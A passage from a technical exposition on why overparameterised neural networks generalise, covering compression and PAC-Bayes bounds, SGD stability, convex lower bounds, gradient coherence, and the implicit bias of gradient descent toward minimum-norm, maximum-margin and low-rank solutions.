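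Finzi and colleagues give another argument that the size term should shrink too. Suppose we encode the training text token by token, using the model as trained so far, and then encode it again using the final model. The difference between the two lengths estimates how much information training has put into the weights. For the Pythia models, this difference grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per training token fell with scale. The resulting bounds are looser than those from rounded weights for the models tested, but Finzi and colleagues estimate that they would become tighter above 20 to 30 billion parameters.

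### Bounds for the network as trained

Several of these guarantees apply to networks that nobody would deploy. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification to the trained models* (Than and Phan, 2025) avoids this by dividing up the input space. But when Bazinet and colleagues computed its bound for a CIFAR-10 network, they got an error bound of 90.58%, no better than the 90% error rate of random guessing.

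Bazinet and colleagues instead compare the trained network $f$ with a simpler surrogate $h$. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\mathrm{err}(h)+\Pr\big[f(x)\ne h(x)\big]$$

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the surrogate's error, and unlabelled images not used to train the surrogate give a bound on its disagreement with the original network. Unlike the surrogate argument of Negrea and colleagues, this one doesn't require knowing which part of the data is noise.

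With compressed surrogates, the bound was 3.45% on MNIST and 35.06% on CIFAR-10, where the trained networks had test errors of 0.50% and 5.84%. With randomised surrogates, it was 4.83% and 28.13%. On CIFAR-10, about 14 percentage points of each bound come from the disagreement between the surrogate and the trained network. The bounds hold for the trained networks themselves, but they rely on priors built from data. The randomised surrogate for CIFAR-10 was pretrained on 60% or 70% of the training set, and its divergence from the prior was only 1.62 because almost all the learning took place during pretraining, which the PAC-Bayes penalty does not measure.

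### Wilson's argument

Wilson argues that these bounds already account for the success of overparameterised networks. His central idea is the soft inductive bias, which keeps every function in the hypothesis class but prefers some of them when several fit the data equally well. A hard bias instead removes functions from the class, for example by allowing only straight lines.

His example is a polynomial of high degree, trained on the loss

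$$\text{data misfit}+\sum_j\gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad\gamma>1$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. Higher powers are more expensive, so the model uses them only if the data require them. Points on a straight line give a straight line, while pure noise gives a curve that passes through every point. In Wilson's experiments, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, for every sample size and target he tried. It can memorise and still generalise, as neural networks can, without any mystery.

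The penalty in the countable-hypothesis bound depends on the function that training found, not on how many others the network could represent. A class that can fit noise can therefore still have a useful guarantee. According to Wilson, larger networks often have a stronger bias towards compressible functions, which would explain why adding parameters helps.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In the document-level experiments, the bound improved slightly as GPT-2 grew, from 12.12 bits at 124 million parameters to 12.01 at 849 million. In the token-level experiments, where the models were rounded only after training, it worsened from 7.61 at 124 million to 10.47 at 774 million. Rounding isn't designed to find the shortest description, so these results don't refute Wilson's claim, but they show that it depends on the compression method. Wilson also calls the CIFAR-10 bound of 16.6% surprisingly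 tight, but that bound uses a prior built from part of the training set, and the corresponding bound for learning from scratch is 58.2%.

Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous for their linear classifier. The reason is easiest to see with the countable-hypothesis bound. Its penalty depends on the classifier but not on the sample, so it must also cover the gap between the classifier's test error and its error on the sample with negated noise, which is almost 1. With 100 examples, $\ln 1/P(h)$ must therefore be at least about 196 nats, or 280 bits, for almost every training set, whatever the prior.

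Without its noise weights, the classifier fits in a short file. But a bound for this simplified classifier does not apply directly to the trained network, and we need something like Bazinet and colleagues' disagreement term to connect the two.

A more basic limitation is that all these bounds certify a solution after training. They hold for any network with a low training error and a short description, whether it came from SGD, luck or an exhaustive search. Whoever computes the bound chooses the prior, and as Wilson points out, the model need not use it. In the toy problem with ripeness scores, a prior that favours few non-zero weights would assign a small penalty to the solution that uses ripeness alone, but this does not explain why gradient descent puts most of the weight on ripeness. The polynomial's loss includes a term that favours some solutions over others, but the loss of a network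 trained without weight decay has no such term.

Researchers who compute these bounds also leave open why training finds networks of low complexity. Dziugaite and Roy suggested studying whether SGD necessarily produces the structure that their bounds exploit. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their information estimate shows that a model's complexity is low but not why. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to favour compressible functions more strongly, though he doubts that the noise in SGD matters much. Lotfi and colleagues' results support that doubt, since their best bounds for a CIFAR-10 network were 74.7% with SGD and 75.3% with gradient descent on the whole training set at once. But both methods are forms of gradient descent, so the comparison does not rule out gradient descent itself as the source of the preference.

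The preference may come from the architecture. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that map seven binary digits to one, a task with 128 possible inputs. They drew the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity grew. This prior over functions is a property of the network itself, unlike the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound.

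They then weakened the preference by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, and trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit a training set of that size exactly. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker preference made many more errors on the remaining inputs, and further training with a variant of SGD did not eliminate the difference. So at least in these small networks, finding a compressible solution depends on a preference present before training starts.

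## Bounds based on the stability of the training algorithm

A stability bound depends on the training method and on how much the trained model changes when we replace one training example, whereas the guarantees so far apply to a finished network regardless of how it was trained. If no single example has much influence on the model, the method cannot have memorised any of them.

### Why stability limits the gap

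Write $\ell(S,z)$ for the loss on example $z$ of the model that an algorithm produces from the sample $S$. The algorithm has uniform stability $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(S,z)-\ell(S',z)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

for every example $z$ and all samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in a single example. The average is over the algorithm's own random choices. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use this form. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, had defined uniform stability by removing an example instead of replacing it. Researchers also call a minimum stable if gradient descent with a given step size stays near it, which is a different idea.

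The proof that stability limits the gap takes a few lines. Let $z_i$ be an example in $S$, let $z'$ be a fresh example, and let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z'$. The average training loss is $\mathbb E[\ell(S,z_i)]$. Since $z_i$ and $z'$ are independent draws from one distribution, exchanging their names does not change the average, so the training loss also equals $\mathbb E[\ell(S^{(i)},z')]$. The average true loss is $\mathbb E[\ell(S,z')]$, because $z'$ is new to a model trained on $S$. Subtracting gives

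$$\mathbb E\big[L-L_S\big]=\mathbb E\big[\ell(S,z')-\ell(S^{(i)},z')\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The average gap equals the average extra loss on an example when the model has not trained on it. The shopper's notebook rule gets a good mango wrong only if that mango is missing from the notebook, so its extra error is the share of good mangoes.

This argument does not use a hypothesis class. Bousquet and Elisseeff mention the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies a point by a vote among the $k$ most similar training examples. The functions it can produce have infinite VC dimension, so uniform convergence gives no useful bound, but the rule is stable because each training example affects only the votes near it.

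Uniform stability can be too strict, because it must hold for the worst $z$. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier has a gap of only about 0.00003, but its uniform stability is about 1, because training on an example almost always makes the classifier wrong on a copy of that example with the noise negated, which it would otherwise classify correctly. The average version of stability equals the gap, so it would give the right answer here, but it is usually no easier to calculate than the gap.

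### Two runs of SGD

Hardt and colleagues proved uniform stability for SGD by comparing two runs. They assume that the loss on each example is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. They also assume that the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move, and $\beta$-smooth, so its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times that distance.

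Run SGD on $S$ and on $S'$ from the same starting point, with one example per step and the same random choices. With probability $1-1/m$, both runs use the same example at a given step. If the step size is at most $2/\beta$, the step cannot move the two sets of parameters further apart. For the loss $\tfrac12\beta w^2$, for instance, a step multiplies the distance by $|1-\eta\beta|$, which is at most 1. With probability $1/m$, the runs use the example on which the samples differ. Each run then moves by at most $\eta_t L$, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta_t L$. The average distance therefore grows by at most $2\eta_t L/m$ per step, and the loss differs by at most $L$ times the final distance:

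$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

One pass with step size $1/\sqrt m$ takes $m$ steps, so the step sizes add up to $\sqrt m$ and the bound is $2L^2/\sqrt m$, which does not depend on the number of parameters. For $L=1$ and $m = 10{,}000$ examples, the bound is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten passes at the same step size.

To bound the true loss as well as the gap, Hardt and colleagues added a standard bound on how closely SGD approaches the lowest training loss, and chose the step size to minimise the total. After one pass, the average of the parameters over all steps has an expected true loss at most $\sqrt3\,DL/\sqrt m$ above the lowest training loss, where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser. As the number of passes grows, the factor $\sqrt3$ falls towards $\sqrt2$. Extra passes do not weaken the bound in this theory because the chosen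 step size shrinks as the number of passes grows, which keeps the sum of the step sizes between $0.58$ and $0.71$ times $D\sqrt m/L$.

With weight decay of strength $\mu$, the bound for a convex loss becomes $2L^2/(\mu m)$, which does not depend on the number of training steps. Hardt and colleagues left open whether momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, harms stability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) proves stability bounds for two common forms of momentum, again for smooth convex losses.

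### Convex problems that separate the methods

In stochastic convex optimisation, one can prove which methods generalise. The parameters are a vector $w$ of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions, and the loss on each example is convex and Lipschitz in $w$, but not necessarily smooth. The aim is a true loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

One pass of SGD with step size of order $1/\sqrt m$ needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, whatever the dimension. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) explains that the gradient on a fresh example is on average the gradient of the true loss, so SGD minimises the true loss directly as long as every example is new. The proof therefore does not use the generalisation gap.

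Uniform convergence does depend on the dimension. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) describes an early construction by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan. Each example is a list of $d$ coin flips, and the loss of a weight vector $w$ is the sum of $w_k^2$ over the coordinates where the coin shows 1. With 10 examples and 10,000 coordinates, some coordinate almost certainly shows 0 in all ten. Setting the weight on that coordinate to 1 and all others to 0 gives a training loss of 0 and a true loss of one half.

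This construction needs a dimension exponential in $m$. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced that to a multiple of $m$. He fixes a large collection of unit vectors that point in clearly different directions, and each example is a random half of the collection. The loss of $w$ on an example is the larger of $1/2$ and the largest inner product of $w$ with a vector in the example. If $w$ is a vector in the collection that is missing from all $m$ training examples, its training loss is $1/2$. A fresh example contains that vector with probability $1/2$, and the loss is then 1, so the true loss is at least $3/4$. A given vector is missing from all $m$ examples with probability $2^{-m}$, and a space whose dimension is a multiple of $m$ has room for more than $2^m$ such vectors, so at least one is likely to be missing.

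*The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) proved that any method that minimises the training loss needs fewer examples than uniform convergence does, though the number still grows with $d$. The table gives the worst-case number of examples, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method or guarantee | Examples needed | For $d=10{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
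|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence for all parameters | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Any minimiser of the training loss | $d/\varepsilon+1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,100 |
| Full-batch gradient descent, $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps | $d/\varepsilon+1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,100 |
| Full-batch gradient descent, $1/\varepsilon^4$ smaller steps | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 |
| SGD, one pass | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 |

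Full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, does worse than one pass of SGD because it can be unstable when the loss has kinks. Amir and colleagues describe an example in which the loss on nearly every training example is the largest coordinate of $w$, or zero if no coordinate is positive. Gradient descent started at zero stays there. If we add one example whose gradient pushes every coordinate very slightly above zero, each later step lowers the largest coordinate by $\eta$, and a different coordinate becomes the largest. After $T$ steps, the parameters are about $\eta\sqrt T$ from where they started. With the usual step size of $1/\sqrt T$, one example has therefore moved them by 1, the full radius of the allowed region.

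All the solutions in this example generalise, so instability alone does not cause overfitting. Amir and colleagues combined instability with a problem that has bad minimisers, and showed that gradient descent can move towards one of them. Their proof required a dimension exponential in $m$. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) reduced this to roughly $m^2$, and *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) reduced it to a multiple of $m$. With common settings, gradient descent is therefore no better in the worst case than an arbitrary minimiser of the training loss.

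SGD can generalise much worse once it starts to reuse examples. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that with a step size of $1/\sqrt m$, a second pass can raise the true loss from within about $1/\sqrt m$ of the optimum to a constant distance above it. From the end of the second pass onward, the worst-case excess loss after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ is of order $1/(\eta T)+\eta\sqrt T$. The best step size makes this about $T^{-1/4}$, so matching the accuracy of a single pass takes around $m$ passes. They also showed that after one pass the training loss can be far above its minimum even though the true loss is nearly optimal, so a guarantee that relies on a small gap between training and true loss would miss this case.

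Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a problem in $6m$ dimensions. With probability at least one half, every solution whose training loss is within about $m^{-3/2}$ of the minimum generalises badly. Part of the parameter vector records which examples are in the sample, and the loss uses this record to push the other parameters towards values that fit those examples but do badly on others. The minimiser is unique, so no implicit bias could help a method that reaches it. One-pass SGD still succeeds because it stops well short of the minimum.

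These lower bounds describe worst cases, and gradient descent may generalise much better on the convex problems met in practice. They also rely on non-smooth losses, and the effect of long training on smooth losses remains an open question. But they show that convexity and a low training loss are not enough to guarantee generalisation, and practitioners usually train image classifiers for many passes, until the training loss is almost zero.

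### Why the bounds weaken for networks

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so a gradient step on the same example can increase the distance between the parameters of two training runs. If the loss is $\beta$-smooth, each step can multiply this distance by up to $1+\eta\beta$. With $\eta\beta=0.1$, the distance could grow by a factor of up to about $10^{41}$ over 1,000 steps.

Hardt and colleagues kept the product under control with steps that shrink like $c/t$, where $t$ counts the steps. They also used the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it meets the example on which the samples differ, and until then the two runs are identical. By that time the steps are already small. For a loss between 0 and 1, leaving out constants, they obtained

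$$\varepsilon\lesssim\frac{T^{\,1-1/(\beta c+1)}}{m}$$

For 50,000 images and ten passes with one image per step, the right-hand side is 0.014 if $\beta c=1$ but 2.7 if $\beta c=9$.

Few people train networks with steps that shrink as fast as $1/t$. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained faster and reached better accuracy on CIFAR-10 with steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ than with steps proportional to $1/t$. The paper also proves a stability bound for the larger steps. The bound applies to networks in which multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, so only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class. With the larger steps, the change in direction per step can still shrink like $1/t$. But the proof requires noisy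 labels and a training loss that never falls below half the best achievable true loss, which excludes interpolating solutions.

In practice, networks are more stable than the theory guarantees. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' parameters grew sublinearly with the number of steps, although the theory allows exponential growth. This distance tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10, halving the step size roughly halved the gap.

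Even with sharper constants, the bound would depend on the data only through $L$ and $\beta$, so it would give much the same value for real and random labels unless $L$ or $\beta$ differed greatly between them. Networks can memorise random labels with only a small constant factor more training than real labels need, so any valid bound of this kind must be large, even for real labels, at training times close to the usual ones. Chatterjee and Zielinski infer that practitioners train for long enough that SGD is no longer stable for every dataset. If SGD is stable on photographs, this must be partly due to properties of the photographs.

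### Gradients that agree

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that the reason is agreement between the gradients of different examples. Stability then depends on the data, because removing one example hardly affects a parameter that many examples push in the same direction, such as the ripeness weight in the toy problem, but greatly affects a parameter that only that example pushes.

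Chatterjee and Zielinski measure this agreement, which they call coherence, by

$$\alpha=\frac{\big\|\frac1m\sum_i g_i\big\|^2}{\frac1m\sum_i\|g_i\|^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. It is 1 if all the gradients are identical and $1/m$ if they are perpendicular and equally long. The product $m\alpha$ is roughly the number of examples, including itself, that each example helps at a given step. For the four mangoes with ripeness scores it is 2.5, and without the scores it is 1.

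They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by plain SGD without explicit regularisation, and again with the images replaced by random noise, and measured coherence on 50,000 examples. Both networks fitted their training data. On real images, $m\alpha$ started near 1, peaked at about 40 within the first few epochs, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and returned to about 1 at the end. On noise it followed a similar course at much lower values. They infer that networks learn shared patterns when the data contain them and otherwise fit examples one at a time.

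They also proved a bound that extends the two-run argument:

$$|\text{average gap}|\le\frac{L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\sqrt{2(1-\alpha_t)}\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}(1+\eta_k\beta)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the coherence just before step $t$. Early disagreements count for more because every later step can amplify them. But when $m\alpha$ is 40, $\alpha$ is only 0.0008, which lowers the square root by about 0.04% compared with no coherence. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the bound extremely loose and useful only qualitatively. It cannot explain the difference between a network that recognises photographs and one that has memorised noise.

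Experiments that change the training algorithm give more direct evidence. Taking the median of the examples' gradients for each parameter, instead of their mean, removes gradient components that come from only a few examples. In the toy problem, the weights on the individual marks then stay at zero, and the model uses ripeness alone. If the toy problem has no ripeness scores, the generalisation gap closes only because the model no longer fits its training data. Chatterjee and Zielinski report that similar changes to training reduce memorisation and improve generalisation in real networks.

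Coherence measurements do not always clearly separate real images from noise. With AlexNet, coherence on noise also reached a surprisingly high peak, though it was lower and came later in training than the peak on real images. Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute this to averaging over the whole network. In the first few layers, $m\alpha$ stayed close to 1 on noise and was much higher on real images, while the later, fully connected layers had similar values on both. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes a 2020 study that found further evidence linking gradient agreement to generalisation, but called the connection "complicated". It also points out that once a network has learned the ordinary examples, a small set of difficult ones strongly influences the average gradient.

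The theorem also takes the value of coherence as given, so it has to be measured during training. Two photographs of dogs may have no pixel values in common, unlike the mangoes with their ripeness scores, and the theory does not explain why a deep network's gradients on the two photographs should agree.

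## Which solution gradient descent picks when many fit the data

When many parameter settings fit the training data exactly, the loss alone does not determine where training ends. For several simple models, researchers have proved which of these settings gradient descent reaches. The shortest proof is for linear regression.

### The shortest solution in linear regression

Suppose a linear model with output $w\cdot x$ has more weights than training examples and is trained on half the squared error. The gradient on example $i$ is $(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$, which is a multiple of the input $x_i$. If training starts from $w=0$, every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs and always have the form $\sum_i a_ix_i$.

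Let $\hat w$ be the interpolating solution that training reaches, and let $v$ be any other. Both give the same outputs on the training inputs, so $(v-\hat w)\cdot x_i=0$ for every $i$. Since $\hat w$ is a combination of the $x_i$, it follows that $(v-\hat w)\cdot\hat w=0$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|v\|^2=\|\hat w\|^2+\|v-\hat w\|^2$$

Every other interpolating solution is therefore longer than $\hat w$, which is the minimum-norm solution.

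Suppose there is one training example, with input $(1,2)$ and target 5. The interpolating solutions are the points on the line $w_1+2w_2=5$, including $(5,0)$ and $(1,2)$. Starting from zero, every gradient step is in the direction $(1,2)$, and the only solution in that direction is $(1,2)$. Its length is 2.24, while $(5,0)$ has length 5. Training that starts from $(3,0)$ also moves in the direction $(1,2)$ and ends at $(3.4, 0.8)$, the solution closest to the starting point.

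In the toy problem with ripeness scores, gradient descent put a weight of 0.8 on ripeness and 0.2 on each of the four marks. This is the minimum-norm solution. Its weight vector has length 0.89, compared with 1 for using ripeness alone and 2 for using the marks alone.

A similar rule holds for at least one kind of non-linear network. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Rotating the hidden weights leaves the output of such a network unchanged, so the solutions form a continuous set. For very high-dimensional inputs and small steps, one pass of SGD ends at the solution closest to the starting weights, because a certain quantity stays constant during training. All of these solutions compute the same function, so which one SGD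 reaches does not affect predictions.

### The widest margin in linear classification

The usual classification losses have no minimum. The logistic loss, for example, is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) times the output. It shrinks as $z$ grows but never reaches zero. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up that classifier's weights always reduces the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that regression has a set of finite solutions, but in separable classification the meaningful object is the direction in which the weights grow. That direction determines every prediction, because the predicted class depends only on the sign of the output.

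Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size behaves as

$$w(t)=\hat w\ln t+\rho(t)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Among vectors of the same length, it has the largest margin on its worst training example, which makes it the maximum-margin separator. For almost all datasets the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded, so the direction of the weights tends to that of $\hat w$, whatever the starting point.

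The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. Once the outputs are large, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to about $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is its margin. An example with margin 5 has about 150 times the weight of one with margin 10. Doubling the length of the weights changes these margins to 10 and 20 and raises the ratio to about 22,000. The examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, eventually contribute almost all of the gradient. The weights become a combination of these examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that the maximum-margin separator satisfies.

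The direction converges very slowly. Its distance from the limit shrinks like $1/\ln t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the distance.

This slow change may explain a common observation about networks. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without regularisation.

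| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The loss on held-out images more than doubled while the error on them fell. In the linear theory, growing weights raise the loss on every example the classifier still gets wrong, even as the classifier's direction improves. However, the theorem does not cover this network, and the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points after epoch 400.

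The limit also depends on the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin separator for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of $z$. For losses with heavier tails, it can converge to a different direction.

With more dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions classify the training data correctly, and some of them generalise badly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the theorem identifies the direction gradient descent approaches, and a standard margin bound then limits that direction's error. The bound is useful only if the data allow a wide margin. In the linear problem of Glasgow and colleagues, a classifier with 94% of the maximum margin could still predict no better than chance. If the margin after $t$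 steps fell short of the maximum by a fraction of exactly $1/\ln t$, reaching 95% would take about 500 million steps. Gradient descent converges much faster on some datasets, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that a run of ordinary length gets close enough.

### Deep networks

A weaker form of the margin result holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. ReLU networks without offsets are homogeneous, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Adding skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally removes this property.

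For a homogeneous network, the normalised margin is the smallest label-times-output on the training set, $q_{\min}$, divided by $\|\theta\|^L$. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They replaced the normalised margin with a smoothed version. For the exponential loss $\mathcal L=\sum_i e^{-q_i}$, where $q_i$ is the label times the output on example $i$, the smoothed version is

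$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\ln(1/\mathcal L)}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

The sum has $m$ terms, and the largest is $e^{-q_{\min}}$, so $\ln(1/\mathcal L)$ lies between $q_{\min}-\ln m$ and $q_{\min}$. Lyu and Li proved that $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases once $\mathcal L$ falls below 1, at which point the network classifies every training example correctly. The parameters grow without limit, so the difference between the two margins shrinks to zero.

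Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction of the parameters converges, and therefore that the normalised margin of every training example does too. Directional convergence is not obvious, because the parameters of some smooth homogeneous functions circle forever. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the margins also converged for a DenseNet, which the theory does not cover because it has offsets and skip connections.

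The limiting direction leads to a KKT point of this problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i$$

The KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) conditions extend the zero-gradient condition to constrained problems. Every optimum of this problem satisfies them, but points that are not optimal can satisfy them too. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed that in fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow that fits the data converges to the direction of a global optimum. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the limit may not be even a local optimum, and for some datasets this happens with constant probability over random starting weights.

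For example, suppose a network has two hidden ReLU units and is trained on two inputs, $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both with the label $+1$. One unit starts pointing straight up, so both inputs activate it, and the other starts pointing down, so neither input activates it. The second unit receives no gradient and never changes, while the first grows until it fits both inputs by itself. The network's normalised margin tends to 0.125, whereas the same architecture would have a normalised margin of 0.26 if it used one unit for each input.

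Vardi and colleagues also found conditions that prevent this failure. If every training input gives every hidden unit a non-zero input, the limit of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network is at least a local optimum. This guarantee does not extend to networks with shared weights, such as convolutional networks.

Even at a true optimum, the architecture determines which functions have a small parameter norm. A fully connected linear network computes $\beta\cdot x$, and minimising its parameter norm minimises the length of $\beta$. In a two-layer linear network with diagonal weight matrices, minimising the parameter norm minimises the sum of the absolute values of $\beta$, which favours sparse solutions. If the only training example is $(1,2)$ and its margin must be at least 1, the fully connected network gives $\beta=(0.2,0.4)$ and the diagonal one gives $(0,0.5)$.

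Lyu and Li's experiments suggest that margins grow slowly in practice. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. The normalised margin reached about 0.00018 with a fixed learning rate, and about 0.0012 with a schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell. The longer training also made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the images, a benefit that follows more directly from a wide margin than lower test error does.

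### Low rank and stage-by-stage learning

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table, which is possible only if the table has some structure, such as low rank. A common approach is to write the table as a product $W=W_2W_1$, a two-layer linear network, and train both factors to match the known entries. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find low-rank tables even when the factors are large enough to represent any table. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

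Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explained the preference through the order in which training learns the parts of a matrix. Their simplest case observes every entry of a symmetric target matrix with non-negative eigenvalues $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$, and factorises $W$ as $UU^\top$. If $W$ starts at $\alpha$ times the identity, its component $\sigma_i$ along the $i$-th eigenvector follows

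$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}=2\sigma_i(\mu_i-\sigma_i),\qquad \sigma_i(t)=\frac{\alpha\mu_i}{\alpha+(\mu_i-\alpha)e^{-2\mu_it}}$$

A component grows in proportion to its current size, so a tiny one barely changes at first. It then rises sharply to $\mu_i$ at about $t=\ln(1/\alpha)/(2\mu_i)$, so components with larger eigenvalues rise earlier. The table shows the two components for eigenvalues 4 and 1, with $\alpha=10^{-6}$.

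| Time | Component with eigenvalue 4 | Component with eigenvalue 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.000007 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.0004 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Around time 3 the learned matrix has almost exactly rank 1, and the second component appears only later. With every entry observed, training eventually recovers the whole target, so the order in which components appear affects only the intermediate matrices. When entries are missing, the order also affects the final matrix, because training can stop at the first rank that fits the known entries.

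Li and colleagues showed that, under some assumptions, gradient flow from infinitely small starting weights is equivalent to a greedy procedure. The procedure searches for the best matrix of rank 1, then raises the allowed rank by one each time it gets stuck without reaching a minimum. This equivalence led them to a counterexample to the nuclear norm conjecture. With three or more layers, the preference for low rank depends much less on how small the starting weights are, so it is more likely to appear at the scales used in practice.

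Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, went further and proved that in some problems no norm describes the bias. In their example, we know three entries of a 2 by 2 matrix and must find $x$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is $-1$ for every $x$, so the rank is always 2 and the two singular values multiply to 1. At $x=0$ both singular values are 1. At $x=10$ they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is close to a rank-1 matrix. Every norm grows without limit as $x$ does, and the nuclear norm is smallest at $x=0$.

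Razin and Cohen proved that gradient flow sends $x$ towards infinity with probability at least one half over the random starting weights. The determinant of the learned matrix cannot change sign during training, and it starts positive about half the time. As training fits the three known entries (1, 1 and 0), the determinant can stay positive only if $x$ grows towards infinity. The matrix's norms then grow towards infinity while the matrix approaches rank 1. The result also holds if the known entries are slightly different.

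There is less evidence that gradient descent prefers low-rank solutions beyond linear networks. Razin and Cohen found a similar preference in experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to one kind of non-linear convolutional network. A tendency towards low rank would favour bounds like that of Ledent and colleagues, but these theorems do not establish it for ReLU networks trained on images.

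### Other optimisers, other solutions

Gradient descent takes the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Measuring length differently gives a different method, which can lead to a different solution. For example, minimising the exponential loss by changing one weight at a time in small steps leads to the maximum margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

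Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, has its own bias. Soudry and colleagues compared it with gradient descent on a small separable dataset in which one coordinate was 20 times larger than in their main example. Gradient descent approached the usual maximum-margin separator. After two million epochs, Adam's separator also fitted the data but pointed in a different direction.

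Muon, an optimiser that some developers of large language models use, treats each weight matrix as a whole. In its ideal form, it sets all the non-zero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1 before taking a step. Earlier work proved that this leads to the maximum margin relative to the spectral norm of the weights. Practical versions approximate this by applying a polynomial to the matrix a few times, and they divide the gradient by its size plus a small constant, usually $10^{-7}$.

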